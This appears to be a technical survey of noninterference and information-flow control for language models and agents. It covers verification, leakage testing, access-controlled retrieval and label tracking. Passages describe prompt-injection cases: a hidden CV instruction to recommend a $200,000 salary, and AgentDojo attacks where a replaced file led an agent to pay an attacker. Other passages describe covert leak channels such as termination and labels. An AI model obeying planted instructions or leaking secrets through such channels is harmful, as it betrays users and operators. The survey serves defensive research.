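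A defense can also limit the secret's influence directly. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, run the model twice for each token, once with the secret in the context and once with it blanked out, and draw the token from a mixture:

λ*P*<sub>with</sub> + (1 − λ)*P*<sub>without</sub>

The system makes λ as large as it can while keeping the mixture within a set distance of *P*<sub>without</sub>. The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that paraphrased court documents. An attacker had to pick the real name, date or case number from five candidates, and succeeded up to 63% of the time with no defense and 26–29% of the time with the mixture. Deleting the sensitive items gave similar protection and only slightly worse text.

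The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It is a form of differential privacy with ε between 16 and 66. Even ε = 16 allows the probability of an output to vary with the secret by a factor of about 9 million, which guarantees almost nothing when there are five candidates. The guarantee also covers only the items that someone has labeled as secret.

When the secret is a number, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training the model to write the protected value exactly as often as it would by chance, like the assistant that picks uniformly among all ten digits. They did not test this, and they don't know how to extend it to secrets in free text, where nobody can list the alternatives.

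### What a negative result would show

A test may find no leak only because the tester used the wrong requests or the wrong decoder. In the main number test, open-ended writing seemed to reveal nothing about two-digit secrets. Fairoze and colleagues then gave six models a one-digit secret, sent them 178 requests taken from real users' conversations, and tried other decoders. They found leaks in all six, even after deleting every digit from the answers. A decoder based on the meaning of the text recovered 61% of Opus's secrets, against 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano had seemed safe with four-digit secrets, but 26% of its one-digit secrets could be recovered from the length of its answers. When the researchers trained the same decoders on shuffled secrets, none did significantly better than chance.

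Small samples can also hide leaks. If a decoder recovers none of 100 four-digit secrets, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which is 300 times better than guessing. A model that passes one test can also fail another. GPT-5.4 revealed little through its stories under the weaker instruction, but decoders recovered 99.5% of the digits of its two-digit secrets.

In most of these experiments the observer chose from a short list, such as 100 numbers, two words, or the presence or absence of one memory. Success on such a list shows a violation of noninterference, but not that anyone could reconstruct a confidential memo. Failure to reconstruct the memo would not show that the model keeps it secret either, because an observer might still be able to tell which of two versions the model had. An operator can test for this by writing both versions and comparing the model's answers.

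## Whether noninterference can be checked for a neural network

Comparing a model's answers for two versions of a secret can prove that the model violates noninterference, but not that it satisfies noninterference, because another prompt might reveal the difference. A proof that the model satisfies it has to cover every prompt and every pair of secrets. Programs called verifiers can produce such proofs for small networks, but language models are far too large for them.

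### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a program must not send anything over a network after it has read a file. A recording of a single run can show that the program broke this rule, and at which step. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. The property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set.

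Noninterference does not fit this form, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. For example, an assistant that picks uniformly among all ten digits sometimes writes its secret digit, but this does not reveal the secret. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces is the complete behavior of one acceptable system. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

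Two runs of a deterministic system are enough to prove a violation of noninterference if they have the same public input but different secrets and different public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k-safety* if every violation shows up in at most *k* runs, each observed for a finite time. Noninterference for a deterministic system is therefore 2-safety.

If a language model answers randomly, getting different answers for two different PINs doesn't prove a leak, because the model might have given either answer for either PIN. One weaker definition, generalized noninterference, allows for this randomness. It requires that for any two runs, there is a possible third run that has the secret inputs of one and shows a public user the same thing as the other. No finite number of runs can refute this, because the required third run might not have happened yet.

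A system that satisfies the weaker definition can also stop satisfying it when its choices are restricted. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for which. It satisfies the weaker definition because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret bit is. A version that always outputs the secret bit only does what the original could already do, but it reveals the secret every time. The same could happen to a language model that satisfies only the weaker definition if its operator sets it to always pick the most likely next token.

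A checker with the weights can avoid the problem, because the network inside a language model is deterministic. It takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step then draws one at random. If the checker treats the probabilities as the output, two runs on texts that differ only in the secret prove a violation when they give different probabilities. If no such pair of texts gives different probabilities, including texts that contain part of an answer, then the distribution over answers is the same whatever the secret is.

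### Joining two copies of the network

*Self-composition* turns a question about two runs of a network into a question about one run of a larger network, called the *product network*. The product network contains two copies of the original, which receive the same public input but may receive different secret inputs. The checker then checks whether the copies' outputs can differ. Clarkson and Schneider prove that *k* copies are enough for any *k*-safety requirement.

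Generalized noninterference needs another method, because the checker has to show that a suitable third run exists for every pair of runs. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) treats this as a game in which one player builds the pair step by step and the other must respond by building the third run. The paper's tool verifies two small example programs in a few seconds.

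Here is self-composition on a network small enough to check by hand. It has a public input *p* and a secret input *s*, both between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron uses the function ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is

*y* = ReLU(*p* + *s* + *b*) − ReLU(*s* + *b*)

where *b* is a fixed number set by training. The second copy has the same *p* but its own secret *s*′:

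*y*′ = ReLU(*p* + *s*′ + *b*) − ReLU(*s*′ + *b*)

If *b* = 0, no neuron ever receives a negative number, so ReLU changes nothing and *y* = *p* + *s* − *s* = *p*. Likewise, *y*′ = *p*. The outputs are always equal, so the network satisfies noninterference even though the secret feeds into both neurons.

Now suppose *b* = −1.9. The neurons that receive *s* − 1.9 and *s*′ − 1.9 always output 0, since neither secret exceeds 1. Each of the other two is "on" if its input is positive and "off" if not, which gives four cases:

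| Neuron receiving *p* + *s* − 1.9 | Neuron receiving *p* + *s*′ − 1.9 | *y* − *y*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | *p* + *s* − 1.9, which is positive |
| Off | On | 1.9 − *p* − *s*′, which is negative |
| On | On | *s* − *s*′ |

The second row is possible, for example with *p* = 1, *s* = 1 and *s*′ = 0. The outputs are then 0.1 and 0, so the network violates noninterference.

A proof covers only the inputs the checker allows. With *b* = 0, the network would also violate noninterference if *s* could be −1, because when *p* = 1 the output would be 0 for *s* = −1 and 1 for *s* = 0.

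Within each case the network is linear, so standard methods can quickly find a violation or rule one out. But the number of cases can double with every added neuron. Verifiers therefore try to dismiss many cases at once by calculating bounds on each neuron's output. Loose bounds cause false alarms. In the network with *b* = 0, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. These bounds alone would allow *y* and *y*′ to be anywhere from −1 to 2, and so to differ by as much as 3, although they are always equal. The verifier then has to split the problem into smaller cases, a method called *branch and bound*, or keep track of how the two copies are related.

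### How hard the question is

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) shows that checking noninterference is no harder than checking whether two networks always give the same output. The reduction uses two copies of the original network, modified to take a public input *p* and two secrets, *s* and *s*′. One copy ignores *s*′ and the other ignores *s*. The copies give the same output on every input exactly when the original satisfies noninterference.

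Checking noninterference for ReLU networks is *co-NP-complete*. A proposed violation is easy to confirm, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a violation or prove that there is none in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Wurm proves this by showing how to quickly turn any logical formula of a standard type into a ReLU network. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs 0 for every input. Otherwise, it outputs 1 for at least one input and 0 for others. When all the inputs are secret, noninterference means that the output never changes, so a fast checker would also quickly determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which would imply P = NP.

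The difficulty depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs:

| Activation function | Difficulty of checking exact noninterference |
|---|---|
| None (the neuron passes the sum on unchanged) | Polynomial time |
| ReLU | co-NP-complete |
| Other functions made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU | In co-NP |
| Sigmoid curves and nonlinear polynomials | ∀ℝ-hard |

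A problem is ∀ℝ-hard if it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution in real numbers, which may be harder than anything in co-NP. Wurm's theorems cover feedforward networks, so they do not directly apply to language models. But language models use smooth functions and multiply activations together, so they are more like the networks in the last row than those in the ReLU row. All these results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to check.

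Wurm also calls exact noninterference the wrong specification for a trained network, because any correlation between the secret and the rest of the training data will make the network violate it, usually by too little to matter. Wurm instead proposes comparing two groups of inputs, such as those with one value of a secret and those with another. For every output that one group can produce, the other must be able to produce an output within some distance of it. This "for every, there exists" form puts the problem one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and Wurm conjectures that it is among the hardest problems at that level.

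Like nondeducibility, this replacement considers only which outputs are possible, so it can miss a complete leak. Consider the network

*y* = ReLU(*p* − *s*) + ReLU(*s* − *p*)

which outputs the distance between *p* and *s*. Let *s* be 0 or 1 and let *p* be anything from 0 to 1. The possible outputs run from 0 to 1 for either secret, so the network passes with a permitted distance of 0. But a user who enters *p* = 0.2 sees 0.2 if the secret is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1.

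A simpler tolerance avoids both problems. For every *p*, *s* and *s*′, require that the two outputs differ by at most τ:

|*N*(*p*, *s*) − *N*(*p*, *s*′)| ≤ τ

This requirement contains no "there exists", so by the argument Wurm uses for exact noninterference, it is still in co-NP for ReLU networks. Wurm lists as an open problem whether a requirement in this easier class can be meaningful for trained networks, and this one seems to be meaningful.

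For a language model, a limit of this kind would imply a guarantee about whole answers. The last layer scores each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If changing the secret never moves a score by more than τ, it never changes a token's probability by a factor of more than e<sup>2τ</sup>. The probability of an answer of *m* tokens then changes by a factor of at most e<sup>2τ*m*</sup>, which is about 1.22 for τ = 0.001 and *m* = 100.

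A checker can detect a leak by finding one pair of secrets with different outputs, but measuring the leak can require counting. For a deterministic network with equally likely secrets and a fixed public input, the min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs, so the checker has to count them all. The complexity class #P covers problems of counting solutions and is at least as hard as NP. Wurm expects the counting versions of questions such as noninterference to be #P-complete for ReLU networks, but has not proved it, and thinks that networks with sigmoid activations may need a class that nobody has defined yet.

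### What current verifiers can handle

In principle, many existing verifiers can check requirements that compare two runs of a network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) proposes connecting copies of the network under test to two small hand-built networks. One generates the pairs of inputs to compare, and the other outputs a number that is negative only if the results break the rule. For noninterference with a tolerance τ, the first would send (*p*, *s*) to one copy and (*p*, *s*′) to the other, and the second would compute τ − |*y* − *y*′|. Any verifier that accepts networks with this kind of structure can then look for a negative output. The paper describes the method but does not test it.

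In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) checked whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, could change the class predicted by four networks with up to 50 neurons each. This resembles noninterference where the attribute is the secret and the observer sees only the class. They ignored predictions to which the network assigned a probability below a chosen threshold, since small changes will always alter some close decisions.

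| Network predicts | Attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| Credit risk | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| Reoffending | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| Reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

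The counterexample at 0.99 is inexact because the verifier can't handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation. When they ran the real network on the counterexample, its confidence was only 0.969. The network therefore satisfies the requirement for thresholds above 0.999 and violates it for thresholds below 0.969, but the result in between is unknown.

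The approximation gets worse as the number of possible outputs grows, and Athavale and colleagues limit their method to networks with two to five outputs. For three outputs, the error in the confidence can reach about 0.17. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their formula gives a possible error of 0.99, which makes the approximation useless because confidence ranges only from 0 to 1. A checker could avoid softmax by limiting changes in the scores instead of the confidence, but it would still have to handle the rest of the network.

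Newer tools keep closer track of how the two copies are related. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that splits the problem by the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies, rather than by whether a single neuron is on or off, as earlier methods did. It was tested on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Each problem was to check that similar inputs give similar outputs, which, like noninterference, requires comparing two runs. The method solved more problems than the earlier approach and took less time. It can still fail to settle a question because it only approximates what each neuron does.

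*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verifying networks with more than a few million neurons remains a challenge, even for requirements on single runs. A language model with 100 layers of 20,000 neurons has two million, but it applies them again to every token. With 1,000 tokens of text and two copies of the model, the product network would have four billion. Existing verifiers are therefore far from proving noninterference for a current language model. Boetius and Leue point out that verifiers have recently handled some requirements that seemed infeasible in 2017. They suggest that this may be because real networks use far fewer combinations of "on" and "off" neurons than they could.

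### What testing can establish

A tester can check noninterference by brute force for one text at a time. If the secret is a four-digit PIN, running the network on the same text with each of the 10,000 possible PINs shows exactly how the PIN affects the next-token probabilities. But there are far too many possible texts to check, so a tester can only try a sample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes testing, which checks a specific input, from proof, which covers every input in a specified region.

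If *n* independent tests find no leak, a tester can put an upper limit on how common leaks are. If each test has probability *q* of finding a leak, the probability that all *n* find nothing is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *q* is at most about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

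The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a tester draws *p*, *s* and *s*′ uniformly between 0 and 1 for the two-neuron network with *b* = −1.9. The outputs differ in just under 1% of tests, so 300 tests have about a 5% chance of missing the leak. A tester who uses only values of *p* below 0.9 will never find the leak. An attacker who knows the network can set *p* to 1, and the output then varies with the secret whenever the secret is above 0.9.

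Testing takes much more work if the tester sees only sampled answers. Suppose a company's assistant says "yes" to a question 50% of the time if there is a merger and 40% of the time if there is not. Telling the two cases apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 265 answers. If the rates are 50% and 49.9%, it takes about 2.7 million. A tester who has the weights can read the probabilities and detect either difference from two runs.

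The behavior might also be hidden on purpose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be networks whose hidden behavior no efficient test will find.

### Auditing differential privacy

Differential privacy is a requirement on the training algorithm, so testing a single finished network can't show whether training met it. Training might have produced the same weights with or without a given record.

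An *audit* estimates how much a record matters by training many models. The auditor trains some with a marked record in the data and some without it, then uses an attack to guess which are which. Let *t* be the probability that the attack says "present" when the record was there, and *f* the probability that it says so when the record was not. Differential privacy requires *t* ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>*f* + δ, so

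ε ≥ ln((*t* − δ) / *f*)

Suppose δ is negligible and the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it. The attack outputs "present" for 500 models in the first group and 10 in the second. The estimated rates give ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 3.2. The audit would be strong evidence against a developer's claim that ε is 2.

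An audit can't confirm such a claim, because it gives only a lower limit on ε. A low result may mean that the attack was poor or that the auditor chose a record that reveals little. The number of models also limits how high the result can be. Even if an algorithm had no privacy and the attack got all 2,000 models right, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 5.6. Proving that it is at least 10 would take about 80,000 models of each kind.

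Black-box testing can't establish differential privacy with δ = 0, because an algorithm may violate it only through very rare outputs. Suppose an algorithm publishes a record in full once in a billion runs and otherwise ignores it. No finite ε allows this, but a tester would need billions of runs to have a good chance of noticing. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves lower limits on how many runs a black-box tester needs, and finds them infeasible for the values of ε and δ usually considered reasonable. It also proves that any privacy guarantee a tester can verify efficiently is weak enough that someone could efficiently tell some pair of datasets apart.

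Developers therefore prove differential privacy from the training procedure. VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 follows from the limit on each record's gradient and the amount of noise added during training. The proof doesn't depend on the finished weights, so it is no harder for a large network than for a small one. It does assume that the code correctly implements the described procedure. If a programming error left some gradients unlimited, the proof would no longer apply, but an audit might reveal the error.

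For a secret that would otherwise be in the context, noninterference can also be proved without understanding the weights. Boetius and Leue note that a network trivially meets the fairness requirement if it never receives the sensitive attribute. Similarly, a model can't reveal a PIN through its answers if the surrounding system keeps the PIN, and everything that depends on it, away from the model.

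## Guarantees from controlling which data reaches the network

Withholding secrets from the network works for both training data and context. The designer assumes that the network may reveal anything it receives, and therefore gives it only data that the reader of its answers is allowed to know. A proof of noninterference then has to cover only access lists and ordinary code.

For the assistant that may tell colleagues only whether its owner is free at a given hour, colleagues could enter the hour in a form. A short program would then look it up in the calendar and pass the model only the word "free" or "busy". Any two calendars that agree about that hour would give the model the same context, so its answers would have the same distribution. The assistant would therefore satisfy delimited release, however the model works.

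### Training data with access lists

Companies often record who may read each document, but training usually ignores these records. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use them to define noninterference for a system that learns from documents. Let *D* be the whole collection and *D*<sub>*U*</sub> the documents that every member of a group *U* may read. The system *f* takes a query *x*, the collection and the group, and returns a random output. It satisfies noninterference if, for every group, every query, every two collections *D* and *D*′ and every set *A* of outputs,

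*D*<sub>*U*</sub> = *D*′<sub>*U*</sub> implies Pr[*f*(*x*, *D*, *U*) ∈ *A*] = Pr[*f*(*x*, *D*′, *U*) ∈ *A*]

Suppose Alice and Bob may read a memo about a merger and Charlie may not. A writing assistant can use the memo when Alice and Bob edit a document together, but not when Alice and Charlie do, even though Alice could open the memo herself.

This version of noninterference protects each record only from people who aren't allowed to read it, so it permits learning, whereas noninterference for every record does not. The access list separates intended readers from everyone else, as a key does for a cipher.

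Wutschitz and colleagues compare several designs:

| Design | Noninterference? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A public model with no company data | Yes | Least useful |
| One model trained further on all the documents | No | Safe only for people who may read everything |
| A separate model for each group, trained further on *D*<sub>*U*</sub> | Yes | Too many models, which need retraining when access changes |
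| A public model that looks up documents in *D*<sub>*U*</sub> for each query | Yes | Has to fit what it needs into the context |

An operator who trains the single model with differential privacy may decide that its weights are safe to share, but that is a declassification and allows some leakage. On two collections of scientific articles, the design that looks up documents worked best among those that satisfy noninterference. It also adapts immediately when someone gains or loses access to a document.

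The access list has to apply to the search too. Suppose the search finds the ten best matches in the whole collection, then removes those the user may not read. A user who gets seven results learns that three hidden documents matched the query.

### One expert for each domain

Looking up documents works well for specific questions, but training may be better for absorbing a lot of text or a house style. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) therefore designed a network whose trained parts can be switched off for users without access. They divide the training data into *security domains*, such as individual code repositories, and train a small module called an expert on each one. For each query, the system picks the few most relevant experts that the user may access and combines either their outputs or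 their weights. Training a separate model for every possible set of permissions would take up to 2<sup>50</sup> models for 50 domains.

Keeping the experts separate is not enough, because networks with experts usually use all the training data to learn which experts suit which queries. The choice of experts could then reveal something about a domain the user is not allowed to read, even if that domain's expert contributed nothing to the answer. Tiwari and colleagues developed three ways of choosing experts and two ways of combining them that use information only from domains the user is allowed to access.

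They tested the design on GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models, with Reddit forums and GitHub repositories as simulated domains. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, improved by 38% on the forum posts and by 44–62% on code relative to a model trained only on public data. When the experts ran in parallel, answers took at most 1.9% longer than with an ordinary model.

Differential privacy would be a poor substitute here, because a domain contains many related records. The forums had between 3,000 and 900,000 samples each. With ε = 8 for one sample, the bound for a domain of 3,000 samples is ε = 24,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. But training one expert per domain becomes impractical if each of a million users is a separate domain, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that differential privacy may suit that case better.

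Later systems put the restricted knowledge in *adapters*, small sets of extra weights for a shared model. According to *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), AdapterSwap has separate adapters for different access levels, and PermissionedLLMs uses similar methods for groups of records that require the same credentials. That paper proposes a single model that takes the user's role into account. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) controls permissions through the model's internal activity, without further training, because role-specific adapters become harder to maintain as the number of roles grows. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes on a model's internal representations. Such methods are easier to maintain, but they lose the guarantee that isolation provides.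 If a single model has received restricted data, that data might affect its answers to anyone, and only tests can indicate how well the controls work.

### Labels that follow data through an agent

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, and its designer often can't know in advance which secrets it will come across. Some systems therefore label each piece of data and give every result the combined labels of all its inputs. If an agent summarizes a secret memo together with an untrusted web page, the summary is labeled both secret and untrusted. A tool that sends email outside the company can then block any text labeled secret. The "untrusted" label guards against *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read.

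Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It tracks labels as follows:

- When a program sends a message to the model, the conversation takes on the message's labels, and the model's reply gets all the labels of the conversation.
- If the model writes code, the program runs that code with the same labels.
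- If a program decides what to do based on a secret, whatever it does as a result is secret too.
- A program can copy or clear a conversation. It can therefore handle a secret memo in a side conversation and keep the main one public.

Their main theorem assumes only that the model's replies to each conversation follow a fixed probability distribution and depend on nothing else. The guarantee holds even if the model follows an attacker's instructions or writes malicious code. It would not cover a service that remembers earlier conversations, because a secret could pass through that memory without a label. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

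Take two starting states that differ only in data whose labels put it out of the observer's reach. Let μ(*r*) and ν(*r*) be the probabilities that the run finishes and the observer sees result *r*. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem then implies that

Σ<sub>*r*</sub> max(μ(*r*), ν(*r*)) ≤ 1

This holds for every program in the language, including those that run code written by the model. If every run finishes, the sum can stay within 1 only if the two distributions are identical, so the program satisfies probabilistic noninterference exactly. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and the theorem applies to the same interpreter that runs their agents.

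### What "termination-insensitive" leaves out

The guarantee is *termination-insensitive*, which means that whether a run finishes may depend on the secret. For example, it allows these probabilities:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Secret is 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The larger probability of "yes" and the larger probability of "no" add up to 1. If the second row were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum would be 1.1, which the theorem rules out. Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between the distributions of results is at most the average probability of not finishing, here 0.25. But an observer who can tell that a run has stopped sees distributions that are 0.5 apart.

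A run also counts as unfinished if a security check blocks it. Suppose each run tests one yes-or-no question about a four-digit PIN and gets stuck if the answer is yes. An observer who sees which runs finish can work out the PIN in 14 runs. CaMeL, an earlier system for protecting agents, has this kind of weakness because it retries blocked programs in a loop outside its label tracking. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, keeps its retries inside the tracked program. It retries on artificial data until its code works, then runs the code on the real data.

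Labels can also leak a secret if the system changes them only when a program changes the data. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL too. The following program reveals whether an account balance is above some threshold:

1. Set *a* and *b* to true. Both are public.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *a* to false.
3. If *a* is true, set *b* to false.
4. If *b* is true, send an email.

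If the balance is high, *a* becomes false and secret. The program then skips the instruction in step 3, so *b* stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, *a* stays true and public, *b* becomes false and public, and no email goes out. In both cases *b* is labelled public, although its value reveals the secret.

In LLMbda, a program can overwrite only the conversation. The run stops if a decision based on a secret would change a public conversation. An observer may notice that it stopped, but the theorem allows for that.

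### Results on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what an agent reads. It has 16 tasks and nine attacks, and they ran each combination three times with each of three models. Randori resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacks. This table shows how often it completed the tasks when there was no attack:

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
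|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 63% | 54% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 67% | Not tested | 71% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 38% | Not tested | 38% |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Files count as untrusted, so the agent needs endorsement for tasks such as paying a bill described in a file. Both successful attacks used this endorsement. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request, and the agent paid it. A second theorem shows that endorsing data this way can't expose secrets, because it changes only whether data counts as trusted.

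The attack results are less impressive than they look. Randori writes its plan before it reads any outside text, and for 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan never uses the tools or files the attack requires. The benchmark also measures whether planted instructions succeed, which is only indirect evidence about secrecy, so the case for secrecy rests on the theorem.

### Why labels spread too far

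In a language model, every token in the context can affect every token of the answer. A system that tracks labels cautiously must therefore give the answer the labels of the whole context. Suppose an assistant has opened 20 documents, one of which is confidential, and someone asks what is for lunch. The system labels the answer confidential, even if it comes word for word from a public menu. If the answer then goes into another conversation, the system labels everything after it confidential too. Researchers call this spread of labels *label creep*.

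The cautious label is justified, since the confidential document may well shift some probability in the answer. But the label also stops the agent from sending anyone the lunch menu, which leaves the agent of little use. Side conversations help when the programmer knows which data to keep apart. Two other remedies let the model read all the inputs and then try to determine which ones mattered.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

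Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, drop the labels of documents that the model did not need. With two labels, public and secret, their method works like this:

1. Give the model the full context *C* and let it write an answer *y*.
2. Compute the perplexity of *y* given only the public documents. If it is at most λ higher than with the full context, treat the secret documents as unnecessary.
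3. In that case, run the model again on the public documents alone, and return the new answer with the label "public". Otherwise, return *y* with the label "secret".

The third step matters most because the text of a public answer comes from a model that received only public documents, even if the estimate in step 2 is wrong or an attacker manipulates it.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, all with different labels, so there were about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. On pairs of news articles, one reliable and one not, the smaller model found 57% of the cases where a less restrictive label was possible. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed the label, it dropped an article that the answer needed. Such errors can make the new answer worse but do not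 put restricted text into it.

However, the choice of label can leak secret information. Suppose a public article says no merger is planned, a secret memo may announce one, and a journalist asks the model whether a merger is planned. If the memo is about something else, the model's answer is no. The article alone supports that answer, so it is labelled public and the journalist receives it. If the memo announces a merger, the model's answer is yes. The article does not support that answer, so it is labelled secret and withheld. The lack of an answer then reveals the merger, just as a selective refusal would.

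The guarantee therefore covers the text of a public answer but not the decision to make it public, because that decision depends on the secret documents. With two labels, the decision can leak at most one bit per question, since the journalist sees either an answer drawn from a fixed distribution or nothing. These bits can add up over many questions.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the reader of the answer is known from the start, the system can skip the search for a label and retrieve only documents that the reader may see. This avoids the leak and meets the definition of Wutschitz and colleagues, so the journalist gets the same distribution of answers whatever the memo contains. The search for a label is useful mainly when nobody knows yet where an answer will go, as with an email that the recipient might forward.

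### Measuring how much each input mattered

Another remedy is to measure influence in bits and act only when it is large. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage in the context, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. It defines the flow from the passage as the mutual information between these changes and the next token the model writes. If the changes have no effect on that token, the flow is zero.

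Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so they prove an upper bound:

flow ≤ ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*) + o(τ)

Here τ is the variance of the random changes, *I* is the identity matrix, and the matrix *M* describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the changes get smaller. The proof, also checked in Lean, assumes that the model responds smoothly near the prompt.

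In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's own hiring criteria, so a system could flag the recommendation.

The bound is proved only for tiny changes to one prompt, whereas noninterference compares every possible secret. The bound therefore doesn't cover changing a PIN from 4821 to 7730. The two-neuron network from the discussion of verification, with *b* = −1.9, shows how a local measure can miss a leak. If the public input is 1 and the secret is 0.5, both neurons are off and small changes to the secret have no effect, so the local measure is zero. But if the secret were 1, the output would be 0.1 instead of 0.

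In practice, even the bound takes too much computation, so Štorek and colleagues estimate it from a few random changes. At the most thorough setting they tested, the estimated scores still differed from the exact ones by about 36%, although they ranked the tokens in nearly the same order. They also scored the behavior of a model with 120 billion parameters by using a different model with 0.6 billion. This substitution changed each measure of detection accuracy by less than one percentage point. It is useful when a model's weights are not public, but the theorem then applies to the small model and not to the one that wrote the answer.

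The scores detect prompt injection better than privacy leaks. On two prompt injection benchmarks, runs in which the attack succeeded ranked above other runs 91–92% of the time (chance is 50%). On AgentDAM, a privacy leak benchmark, the figure was 75%. These tests used the benchmarks' records of which tokens were malicious or private, which a real system would not have.

A score can direct a reviewer to the right passage. Štorek and colleagues pass the highest-scoring passages to another language model, which allows or blocks the action. This replaces the guarantee with an estimated score and the second model's judgment. The decision to block can also leak information, because the score depends on the secret.

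### Secrets without labels

All these methods assume that the labels are correct. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a confidential memo into a public wiki, an expert trained on the wiki learns it, and a system that looks up documents may show it to anyone. Both systems still satisfy their definitions of noninterference, because the wiki is labeled public.

The methods also don't protect information already in the network. LLMbda's theorem compares two runs of the same model, so it doesn't cover secrets in that model's weights. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the answer counts as public whatever it contains, because nothing in the conversation is secret. Similarly, an agent that reads only public job advertisements and office leases may infer that a merger is coming, and its conclusion will be labeled public. A designer could label the network secret, but then every answer would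 be secret too.
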